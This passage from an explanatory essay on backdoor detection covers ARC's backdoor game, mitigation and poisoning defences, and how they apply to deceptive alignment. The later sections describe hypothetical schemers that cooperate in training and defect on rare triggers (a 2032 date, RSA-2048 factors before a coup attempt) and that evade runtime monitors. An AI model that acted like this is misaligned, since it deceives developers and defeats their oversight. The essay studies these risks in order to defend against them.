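The other half, that the class is efficiently defendable, is harder because a function can be pseudorandom even if some of its keys give nearly identical functions. One could extend any pseudorandom function's key with an input z and a bit b, and flip the output on z when b is 1. A tester who doesn't know z will almost never query it, so the new function is still pseudorandom. But two keys that differ only in b give functions that differ only on z, which gives the attacker a valid f*. The defender can read z in this key, but other constructions might conceal such an exception. Christiano and colleagues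 think adapting their proof "might not be too challenging", but they don't give a construction.

They also ask whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. In these circuits, the longest chain of gates from input to output grows only in proportion to log n. Such circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. If this class is efficiently defendable, it would be a more natural example than random tables of a class that is defendable but hard to learn. It was already known to be hard to learn if computing discrete cube roots, a problem in number theory, is hard.

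*Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) adds to the evidence that shallow circuits are hard to learn. It constructs pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth under several assumptions. One is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish noisy parity data from random data. Each example in noisy parity data has a label for whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and some labels are wrong.

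A shallow pseudorandom function gives the attacker an unpredictable f, but to build a backdoor the attacker would also need the obfuscated circuit to have logarithmic depth, because f* must belong to the same class as f. A defender would need a check that works on formulas like Thomas Read's, in which the trigger never gives any gate a rare combination of values. As of December 2026, no published work appears to settle the conjecture or the question about shallow circuits.

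## Can another assumption replace the random trigger?

If f and f* form a valid pair, they still do when they swap places. So when the attacker chooses the trigger, the defender needs some other rule that treats the two functions differently, except in the few small classes whose triggers are recognisable in themselves. ARC presents drawing the trigger at random as one such rule and suggests looking for others.

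| What the assumption restricts | How the trigger arises | What the defender can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The original function, which must have a regular structure | The attacker picks any input | A safe answer on every input |
| The trigger, which must lie close to an ordinary input | The attacker slightly alters a typical input | A safe answer on most altered inputs |
| The attacker's access, to a small share of the training examples | A random draw, which the attacker sees | A correct prediction on most inputs |
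| The attacker's access, to the labels of training examples | The attacker has a rule that makes many inputs triggers | A copy of that rule, given enough labelled triggers |

### Correcting a linear function

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, 2025), Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger instead of having it sampled at random. The attacker doesn't control the true answers or the distribution of inputs, but does supply the model, which can be any function that gives the true answer on most inputs. The true answers take the place of f, and the supplied model takes the place of f*.

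The idea behind their defences is easiest to see with linear functions on strings of n bits. Such a function looks at a fixed subset of the bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If strings are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, then every linear function f satisfies

f(x) = f(x + u) + f(u)

for all strings x and u, because the contribution of u cancels out. For example, let f look at the first and third of four bits, and take x = 1011 and u = 0110. Then x + u = 1101, f(1101) = 1 and f(0110) = 1. Their sum is 0, which is f(1011).

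Suppose the delivered function f* differs from f on at most a fraction ε of strings, and the attacker has picked a trigger x*. The defender draws u uniformly at random and computes f*(x* + u) + f*(u). The string x* + u is also uniform, because adding a fixed string only rearranges the set of all strings. Each query therefore gets a wrong answer with probability at most ε, so the sum is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This holds for every x*, including those on which f* is wrong.

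If ε is 1 per cent, a single try fails at most 2 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over 21 independent tries fails less than once in ten trillion times. The attacker may know f, f* and the method when picking x*, but cannot predict the defender's draws of u. The defender is now protected by the randomness of the queries instead of the trigger.

The technique, called self-correction, dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists first used it to get reliable answers from programs that were wrong on some inputs. It also gives a runtime detector, which rejects x' if the corrected answer differs from f'(x'). On heads, this detector never raises a false alarm, because f is linear and passes the test for every u.

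The attacker can no longer swap f and f*, because the original function must be linear and the backdoored one need not be. The indicator of a single long string is not linear, so the attacker cannot hide an exception in the original. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, because their sum is a linear function that is not always 0, and every such function equals 1 on half of all strings. Only one linear function can therefore differ from f* on less than a quarter of inputs. Self-correction works whenever ε is below 1/4, however long the strings are. The relearning bound would need ε to be far below 1/n, because the VC dimension of this class is n.

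The same reasoning applies to any set of permitted originals in which every two differ on more than a share 2ε of inputs. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, f' differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs, and from every other permitted function on more than that. A defender with unlimited time can therefore find f and compare f(x') with f'(x'), so it doesn't matter who picked the trigger. Decision trees of depth at most 5 are an example when inputs are uniform. If two such trees disagree on some input, they also disagree on every input that matches it on the ten or fewer bits they read, which is at least 1 in 1,024 inputs. Any ε below 1/2,048 is therefore small enough.

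In the game of Christiano and colleagues, f* must come from the same class as f, so a class this spread out would leave the attacker with no valid move. Here f* can be any function, so the attacker can always insert a backdoor, but the defender still wins.

### A safe answer instead of a verdict

True answers are often noisy. For example, two borrowers may submit identical applications, but only one repays. There may then be no exact f to recover, and many different models are about equally accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among these models.

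They therefore aim for mitigation, which means producing a safe answer without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes undetected germs and does no harm if there were none. For each population, the defender specifies a distribution of clean models without reference to the delivered one, such as the distribution that honest training would produce. The mitigation is secure if its output is essentially the same as a draw from this distribution, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. Such an answer is called canonical.

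The attacker has almost no influence over a canonical answer, but that answer can still be wrong. It is therefore not enough to win the 2024 game, because a defender who always distinguishes the two cases must in effect know f(x') exactly. A difference between the canonical answer and the delivered model's answer also does not prove tampering, since honestly trained models make mistakes.

The defence requires the delivered model to be accurate on average and the true answers to have the assumed structure. The defender can check the first condition with a modest number of correctly labelled examples, but in general has to take the second on trust.

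One of the constructions outputs an entire clean model for uniform inputs. It relies on the fact that any function from bit strings to 1 and −1 is a weighted sum of parities, where each parity is a linear function of the kind above with its outputs written as 1 and −1. Suppose every nonzero weight in the true function is at least τ in size. The defender queries the delivered model to list the parities with large weights, then estimates those weights from correctly labelled examples, without using the model. If the delivered model is accurate enough, its errors cannot add a parity to the list or remove one, so the list is the same whichever accurate model the attacker chose. Nothing else the attacker controls affects the clean model.

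For decision trees of depth 5, τ is 1/16, and the theorem allows the delivered model to err on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or about one in 37,000. For trees whose depth grows like log n, this mitigation runs in polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone. If they are right, having the untrusted model saves the defender substantial computation.

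### Nearly linear functions of real numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a theorem for numerical models that lets the defender correct only the answer they need. Inputs are drawn uniformly from a convex region in n dimensions, and the theorem assumes that the true answers and the delivered model are both nearly linear. On at least 99 per cent of inputs, the true answer must lie within δ/20n of one fixed linear function, and the delivered model must lie within δ/20n of the true answer. At any input x*, the defender then obtains an answer within δ of the linear function, except with negligible probability. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the defender needs no fresh examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch requires a number of examples at least proportional to n.

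The formula for bits does not carry over, because x* − u may fall outside the region and its distribution depends on x*. The defender instead works along straight lines:

1. Draw a random point x from the region, and take the line from x* through x to the region's edge.
2. Draw a second point on this line, favouring distant points in such a way that the second point, taken by itself, is also uniform over the region.
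3. Query the model at both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. Repeat this many times and take the median.

Each query point is uniformly distributed, so the model is probably accurate there. The attacker's choice of x* affects only how the two points are related. Taking the median removes the tries in which a query hit a corrupted point.

The guarantee requires high accuracy because extending a line magnifies errors. In many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its edge. The two random points therefore tend to be close together and far from x*, and small errors at both can become an error about n times as large at x*. Suppose a model estimates the value of houses from 100 measurements, and the defender wants to be within $10,000 of the linear rule on a house the attacker picked. The model must be within $5 of the true value on at least 99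 per cent of houses.

The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ. A second theorem removes this bias with correctly labelled examples, if the noise in the true answers is harmless. It also reduces the error's growth factor from about n to about n^0.9, which for 100 measurements means from about 100 to about 63. For polynomials of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on each line, and the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k.

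### Why mitigation needs assumptions about the data

These theorems all fix the distribution of inputs. A defender with correctly labelled examples can always ignore the delivered model and train a new one, so mitigation is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can achieve this for every distribution.

The argument uses a theorem that Feldman proved in 2009. Suppose a mitigation method worked for every distribution. A learner could then collect a large set of labelled examples and run the method as if this set were the whole population. When the method queries one of the collected inputs, the learner looks up its label. Any other input has probability zero in this artificial population, so the learner can answer those queries arbitrarily. The method must return a function that is accurate on the collected examples,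 and if there are enough of them, the function is also accurate on the real population. The learner has then obtained an accurate function without any delivered model, in about the time the mitigation method takes.

Fixing the distribution alone is not enough. If the true answers are completely random, the answer on one input gives no information about the answer on any other. A query to the delivered model then gives no more information than a random labelled example, so a learner with a number of examples proportional to k + q can replace a method that uses k examples and q queries. Both arguments concern defenders who only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether reading the model's description could help.

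Before relying on this kind of defence, a bank would therefore need to know something about lending, for example that creditworthiness is close to a linear function of the details on the form, and that the forms it receives follow a known distribution.

### Triggers close to ordinary inputs

The dishonest company in the bank example changes only the last digits of an application. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence against small changes of this kind, for models that output a score between −1 and 1. The defender makes a fixed number of copies of the input x, adds random noise of typical size σ to each, and uses the average of their scores instead of the score at x.

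Two inputs that are much closer together than σ have almost the same surroundings, so their averages are almost equal. This is true of any model, even one built maliciously. If a backdoor raises the score from −1 to 1 on 1 per cent of the points around an application, the average there moves by only 0.02. The averaged model must also remain accurate. To show that it does, the proof assumes that the true scores and the input distribution are smooth, so similar applications have similar true scores. The defender can test the averaged model's accuracy on labelled examples.

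Smoothness rules out isolated exceptions in the true function, much as linearity does. The defence also needs a limit on the size of the trigger. A larger σ protects against larger changes to the input but blurs the model more, and an attacker who knows σ can design triggers that change the input more.

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues object that an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model everywhere around that input without noticeably lowering average accuracy. This is possible because the averaged score barely changes when any application is altered, but is accurate only for most applications. The guarantee therefore requires the original application to be a typical draw from D, not one the attacker picks, although the attacker may choose how to alter it. Self-correction avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over the whole input space instead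 of the area around x*.

### Poisoned training data

The remaining assumptions limit how the backdoor gets into the model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training examples, and someone else honestly trains the model on them. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who want a wrong prediction on one particular input, such as a loan applicant who can alter some of the bank's past records.

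The attacker sees the training examples and the target input, then replaces up to a share η of the examples with anything they like. The learner trains on the altered set and predicts the target's label. If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is again the VC dimension. If d is 100 and the attacker can replace 10 records in a million, that error rate is on the order of 0.1 per cent. The voting defence relies on this result, with ε in place of η.

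Restricting the attacker to the training data does not remove the need for a random target. The attacker still chooses the distribution first, then the training examples and the target are drawn at random, and finally the attacker tampers with the examples. Hanneke and colleagues point out that no learner can be right about every input from a finite number of examples, even if nobody tampers with them. So an attacker who could choose the target would pick an input that the learner already gets wrong.

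Their learner can certify how many examples an attacker could replace without changing a given prediction. The certificate holds even if the attacker chooses the target, because it concerns that input alone. But the learner can issue useful certificates only for most inputs, so the attacker would choose one of the others. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction may still be wrong.

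The guarantee is weaker when no function in the class fits the data perfectly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that the unavoidable error beyond that of the best function in the class is then about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With the numbers above, that is roughly 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

They explain the square root with a coin whose bias the learner does not know. The learner sees many tosses and must guess one more. The attacker knows the outcome of that extra toss and may change a share η of the others. A good learner must go from almost always guessing tails to almost always guessing heads as the coin's bias rises from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. This interval contains about 1/√η steps of width η, so in at least one of them the probability of guessing heads must rise by about √η. If the coin's bias lies there, the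 attacker can push the evidence one step up or down, away from the true outcome.

The learner that achieves this rate must make random choices. Its probability of picking a function falls exponentially with that function's training error, much like the Boltzmann distribution in the defence that averages over nearby functions. Chornomaz and colleagues also show how to keep the guarantee when the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance.

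### Treating the strongest feature as the backdoor

A defender who has the poisoned training set could try to find the bad examples and delete them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this task has no well-defined answer without further assumptions. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. A training set in which cats happened to wear hats would have had the same effect. They also found a trigger in unaltered data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on that data answer "tennis ball".

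Existing defences depend on assumptions that an attacker can violate. Some assume that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones in the model's internal representations, but attackers have designed poisoned examples that can't be. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. Still others assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, but many useful features in real data appear in only a few examples.

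Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To measure strength, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k other examples with that feature were in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one additional example. To illustrate these quantities, they put a small red square on 1 per cent of the pictures in a standard training set, relabelled those pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical defence uses a cheaper approximation to find the examples with the strongest feature, and removes them before training. It worked against a range of standard attacks.

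This breaks the symmetry by ignoring where a feature came from. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the defence removes the natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by arguing that the natural feature would also be the more effective trigger. But strong features can be useful, as in their example of a rare dog breed, where accuracy improves quickly with each additional picture. The defence also requires the training set, which the bank does not have if the company delivers only a finished classifier.

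### Installing a backdoor through labels

Kaneko considers attackers who want a family of triggers and have a secret rule V that determines which inputs belong to it. The attacker labels each training input as a trigger or not, according to V, and pairs the triggers with the unwanted response. V can influence training only through these labels, so the initial weights, the random choices made in training and everything else must be independent of V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor.

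Under these conditions, installing the backdoor amounts to learning V. Anyone can use the finished model as a classifier by running it on an input and checking whether the unwanted response appears. If the response appears on most triggers and is absent on most other inputs, this classifier agrees with V on most inputs. Training on labelled examples therefore cannot install a rule that is hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples can copy any rule that such training does install.

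A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it, and if it is stored in the weights, the attacker could only have put it there through the labels. This argument does not apply to the signature-based and obfuscated backdoors, because their attackers write the function directly, or to the random-feature backdoor, because its attacker tampers with the random draws.

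Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs in the first experiment were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the products, and the sequence was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender trained the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers.

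| Rule, with 10,000 poisoned triggers | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still separated their own training triggers from other training inputs with accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, so they had memorised examples without finding the rule. With only 16 numbers, the rule is not cryptographically secure, so this result shows the limits of the usual training method, not of all efficient algorithms.

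In the second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of the secret strings, of which there were up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples at every level of difficulty. Kaneko then replaced the defender's correct labels with labels from trigger inversion, which uses only the backdoored model. These labels worked as well as the correct ones for one or two strings, but required more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy even with 10,000 examples. A third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was within 0.02 of it for each attack.

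The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative, labelled examples of triggers. If a company uses its backdoor only once, on one application, the bank has no examples to learn from beforehand. Kaneko also claims only to reconstruct the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor in a model or removing it. A bank could use the reconstructed rule as a runtime filter, but the rule is only accurate on average over the distribution of triggers. An attacker who can predict its mistakes could choose a trigger that the filter misses.

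### Four proposed variants of the game

ARC lists four ways to change the game so that something other than the random draw constrains the attacker:

- The original function must be the result of learning from a dataset.
- The trigger must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check, and the attacker may otherwise choose it freely.
- The attacker has a limited computational budget.
- The defender can see a record of the attacker's computation.

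Research on data poisoning covers a version of the first variant in which the attacker can also alter part of the dataset. The results of Chornomaz and colleagues and of Kaneko came after ARC's proposal. As of December 2026, there appears to be no comparable formal study of the other three variants, but the indicator functions can be used to test them informally.

Suppose first that the condition takes a lot of computation to check. For example, let inputs be uniform 256-bit strings, and require the trigger to be an output of some pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. At most one string in 2^128 qualifies. A defender with unlimited time can try every seed and reject any string that qualifies, catching every trigger with almost no false alarms. An efficient defender cannot tell the generator's outputs from random strings. The attacker can therefore generate two strings, a and b, and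 play f = 1_a, x* = a and f* = 1_b as before. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the defender sees an indicator of one generated string together with another string that looks random. For this class, an efficient defender would win nearly always against a random trigger, but has only a negligible advantage over guessing under this condition. The condition might help more if f* had to recognise every string that satisfies it, because the defender could then look for that computation inside f*.

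Limiting the attacker's computation does not stop the attack on the indicators, which only requires two random strings. It could matter for the attack on circuits, because obfuscation is so slow. But a limit that allowed any polynomial amount of computation would not stop the attack on circuits, because that attack runs in polynomial time.

How much a visible computation helps the defender depends on how much of it the defender sees. For the indicators, a record that covers only how the attacker made the function the defender receives is useless, because on tails it includes the random draw of b but not a. If the record also covers how the attacker made the original function f, the defender can evaluate f at x' and never loses. For the obfuscated circuits, the shorter record is enough. The attacker makes f* by puncturing the key K, so K appears in the record, and a defender who has K never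 loses.

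## Does the random trigger fit models that learn to deceive?

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had deceptive alignment in mind rather than a dishonest supplier. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards, behaves well while it appears to be in training, and stops cooperating once it sees signs that training is over. Ordinary training would produce this behaviour without anyone planting it, and developers may miss it because the system does well on everything they test.

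Christiano and colleagues map this danger onto the game as follows:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The inputs that occur in training |
| Original function f | A model that cooperates on every input |
| Backdoored function f* | The deceptive model |
| Trigger x* | An input on which the deceptive model defects |

Runtime detection suits models that learn to deceive, because developers can still run a monitor or change the model when an input arrives. In this setting, the training process takes the attacker's place. ARC acknowledges that an attacker without limits always wins, but that any particular limit may be unrealistic for training. The deceptive model differs from the cooperative one in its reasoning about whether it is in training. ARC found this difference hard to formalise and used the random trigger as a simpler stand-in.

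### Would training remove frequent defection?

With unlimited time, the defender wins with high confidence when ε is small compared with 1/d. ARC argues that deceptive models probably meet this condition. Suppose a model trains on N = cd examples, where c is a constant and d is similar to the number of parameters. If f* differs from f on a share ε of inputs, training will include about cdε examples on which they disagree. When ε is large compared with 1/d, there are many such examples, and training removes the bad behaviour. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small ε.

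How small depends on c, the number of training examples for each unit of d. If ε is 3/(cd) or more, training has at least a 95 per cent chance of including a disagreement. When ε is exactly 3/(cd), the guarantee of 1 − 15dε becomes 1 − 45/c, which exceeds 50 per cent only if c is more than 90 and reaches 90 per cent when c is 450. If data grew more slowly than the number of parameters, c would shrink as models grew and the argument would weaken.

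This calculation also treats f* as fixed before the examples arrive, whereas training selects f* to fit them. In the worst case, a function that fits all N examples can still be wrong on a share of inputs of order d/N, which here is 1/c and does not shrink as d grows. Tests on fresh inputs from D avoid this problem, because the finished model does not depend on them. If the model cooperates on all of T fresh inputs, ε is below 3/T with 95 per cent confidence. For a model with d of about a billion, a 90 per cent guarantee would need 450 billion tests, and the testers would have to recognise every uncooperative answer.

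These constants come from worst-case proofs and may be less demanding in practice. But a small ε is only one of the guarantee's two requirements.

### Where the trigger comes from

Christiano and colleagues call the random trigger the flaw in their analogy. In the game, the referee draws x* after f is fixed, and the attacker then builds f* around it. With a deceptive model, the last two steps happen in the opposite order. Training produces f* first, and the triggers are whichever inputs f* defects on. The cooperative f may never exist except as the model the developers wanted.

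The reversed order would be harmless if the triggers still looked like random draws. The proofs allow any connection between x* and f*, provided that x* follows D for a fixed f. Suppose many training runs each produced a model that defects on a few odd inputs. If those inputs, pooled across runs, were distributed like ordinary inputs, the guarantees would hold on average over the runs.

A model that looks for signs that training has ended would not produce this spread. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every run that learned this rule would defect on the same kind of input, which is nearly absent from D.

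The guarantee for relearning and voting does not cover such inputs or signed ones, because it limits only the average error over D, and both kinds are too rare in D to noticeably affect that average.

A capable model might choose a trigger that its developers cannot produce. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), an essay with the same title as Hilton's talk, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi repeats an example of Christiano's. A model cooperates until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a public 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, and then attempts a coup. The model doesn't need to know the factors in advance because it can check them by multiplying, much as someone can verify a signature without being able to forge it. Any test distribution that people construct beforehand will give the right factors an extremely low probability. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledges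 the problem but that he knows of no proposed solution.

### Relearning may bring the deception back

Relearning removes a backdoor if none of its samples trigger it, and a deceptive model's answers on D are nearly all cooperative. But that model learned to deceive from cooperative examples, and a new model trained on similar examples may generalise in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore find learning-based defences unsatisfying against deceptive models.

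Voting does not fix this, because the result depends on how a typical relearned model generalises to x*, which the VC dimension does not determine. If each relearned model has a 60 per cent chance of defecting on x*, the chance that a majority of 2,000 votes gives the cooperative answer is below one in 10^17. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the chance that the majority defects is equally small.

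ARC has the same worry about other forms of regularisation, which replace a strange function with a more normal one nearby. Strategies based on reasoning about consequences may be deeper and more general than the alternatives, so a method that favours general strategies could favour deceptive ones. Boltzmann resampling has this weakness if its prior gives deceptive functions a large weight.

Some experimental evidence suggests that regularisation can make bad behaviour worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, made 108 test models by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have known faults. They applied seven methods that train a model to be consistent across samples, prompts or internal representations. Some of these methods reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, in 80 per cent of runs.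 But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, with reductions in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs. They suggest that pressure to be consistent suppresses brittle faults and reinforces stable ones.

The sycophantic models also show how a trigger can arise without anyone selecting it. In their training data, users proposed a greatest common divisor for two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirmed it. This data fits both the rule "confirm correct answers" (f) and the rule "confirm whatever the user proposes" (f*). The two rules differ only on inputs where the user makes a mistake, so those inputs are the triggers, and the models often confirmed the mistakes.

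The experiment only partly tests relearning. Africa and Mani fine-tuned the faulty model further instead of training a new one, and none of their models hid a fault until it judged that training was over.

### Training is not a worst-case attacker

In a 2024 talk, Hilton describes the attacker in ARC's game as a worst-case assumption about training. Christiano and colleagues note that a model's deceptive behaviour has to arise from its architecture and training data. A real training process does not use the defender's strategy to choose an f and an x* that defeat it.

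This gives a defender one advantage. The attack on the indicator functions works only if nobody could predict f's answer on the trigger from its other answers. A cooperative model's answer in 2032 is probably much easier to predict, since it should resemble its answers in earlier years. The examples may then contain enough information to recover f(x*), but the defender still has to find a learner that draws the right conclusion from them.

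On the other hand, training may favour deception even if developers don't intend it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers a model that drifts into ambitious long-term goals and acts to get itself deployed widely. Such a model would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Training would reinforce the drift, and more training might make the model smarter without correcting its goals. This creates pressure to match f on D, which is also what an attacker must do in the game. There is no comparable pressure to evade a runtime detector unless developers also train the model on the detector's verdicts.

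### Looking for the reasoning itself

A defence that examined how the model reached its answer, as the leaf-depth check does for decision trees, might not need a new model. Christiano and colleagues hope it could detect the mechanism a deceptive model uses to determine whether it is in training, because that mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs.

Matolcsi, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), doubts that the mechanism behind a schemer's defection would be inactive during training. The schemer may use the same reasoning throughout, choosing whatever gains it power in the long run, which leads it to cooperate in training and defect later. It may even have taken small subversive actions during training that nobody noticed, so that the later defection is not wholly new.

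Despite this objection, a defender could still look for the conclusion "this is not training", which would be rare on D even if the reasoning behind it were constant. But many harmless conclusions are rare as well. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* had earlier used the diamond to distinguish cases where it stays in the vault from cases where someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to. If a robber arrives with an unfamiliar drill and the AI stops him in a new way, it is unclear whether the AI has acted for an unusual reason. Matolcsi expects such false alarms to be frequent, though he reports that his former colleagues expected fewer. Without a working algorithm, it is hard to say who is right.

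The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since given this line of work lower priority. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". A commenter who had returned to ARC is more positive about the wider agenda. Replying in 2026 to another of Matolcsi's essays, from the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the commenter says ARC has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions than it had a year earlier.

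ARC's current plan is to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically by analysing its weights, which would remove the need to find a trigger by sampling. So far, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has shown that such an analysis can beat sampling for wide, simple, untrained networks with random weights. In small language models of one to four layers, sophisticated sampling methods still did better than methods that analysed the internals. An estimate also needs a distribution of inputs, and the RSA-2048 trigger would have almost no probability under any distribution that people could write down. Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10 per cent.

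### Meaningful and arbitrary triggers

Researchers who test detectors usually plant the trigger themselves, and often use an arbitrary string. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues that a meaningful trigger, such as a date or a sign of weak oversight, is a better model of misbehaviour that arises naturally. The distinction isn't always clear, since a software package's version number is a fixed string but also evidence of the date.

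Detectors that work on a fixed string can fail on a meaningful trigger. Keenan and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger in language models, using a fixed deployment tag and the biography of a software engineer. Both backdoors worked on at least 97 per cent of triggered inputs. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a triggered input as more anomalous than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

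| Detector | Deployment tag | Occupation implied by a biography |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from their normal range (Mahalanobis) | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Error in reconstructing activations (autoencoder) | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Path of activations through the layers (TED) | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Response to small parameter changes (Keenan and colleagues) | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The second model had trained on four times as many examples, so the columns differ in more than the kind of trigger. Johnston and colleagues changed fewer things at once. Their models answered correctly when a prompt named Alice and followed a faulty rule when it named Bob. They then used 16 names for each behaviour and tested a detector on names absent from its trusted examples. This detector, the only one they compared in this way, did worse or no better on every task except modular addition, so some of its earlier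 success had probably come from recognising a name.

A meaningful trigger also covers more inputs than a fixed string, because it can still work when reworded. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to misbehave when the phrase "it looks like a duck" is present. The paper reports misaligned answers 17.5 per cent of the time with that phrase, 23.8 per cent with "it quacks like a duck", and almost never without a trigger. This wider coverage should make the trigger easier to find by sampling, provided that the samples include the right subject. Samples from before 2032 would not include the trigger in Hilton's example, however it is worded.

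Searching for meaningful triggers has had mixed results. Qin and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply to certain subjects, such as fruit or the combination of fruit and snow sports. Knowing only the reply, they looked for internal features that pushed the model towards it. They recovered the trigger in all three cases, including one where the searcher did not know what a colleague had planted. The same methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, a model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, and the search never turned up peanuts.

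*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a smaller difference between the two kinds. The method found phrases about being deployed when the trigger was a deployment tag, and role-play as an archaic character when the trigger was made of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. In both cases, the prompts it found were related to the trigger but did not set off the backdoor.

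Success at detecting planted triggers may also depend on traces that natural deception would not leave. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) works partly by extracting poisoned training examples, which backdoored models tend to memorise. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training would have no poisoned examples to memorise. In all of these experiments, a person also picked the trigger, so none of them measures which triggers a model would arrive at by its own reasoning.

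### What the training record could add

The bank sees only the classifier that the company delivers, but an AI developer has the training data and can save the model at every stage. ARC compares this with the obfuscated circuits, where a defender who has the attacker's secret key wins easily. Hilton suggests watching the data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the same reason for ARC's present plan. It might be impossible to find the structure in finished weights efficiently, so ARC wants to record each new structure as training adds it.

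A saved earlier version of the model could serve as a rough substitute for f. If the deception developed late, the earlier version might still answer x* cooperatively, and a disagreement with the final model would be a warning sign. But the two versions will also disagree wherever the final model has since learned something useful, and a defender would have to distinguish those disagreements from the ones caused by deception. If the deception developed gradually, there might be no earlier version that is both cooperative and capable enough to compare.

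The key settles each case with a single evaluation, and nobody has identified anything in a training record that works like it. The record consists largely of networks that are as hard to understand as the final one. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but finds it much more plausible that training would obscure a model's workings informally, since most trained networks remain largely opaque to the people who study them. In a 2026 example from Christiano, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems by running it, but he knows of no way to predict that rate by analyzing how the model works.

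A complete record of how a model was trained can be short and explain little about the model. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that the rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network that trained without human data. A developer with the equivalent record for a deceptive model could run the training again, but the new model might defect on the same inputs as the old one.
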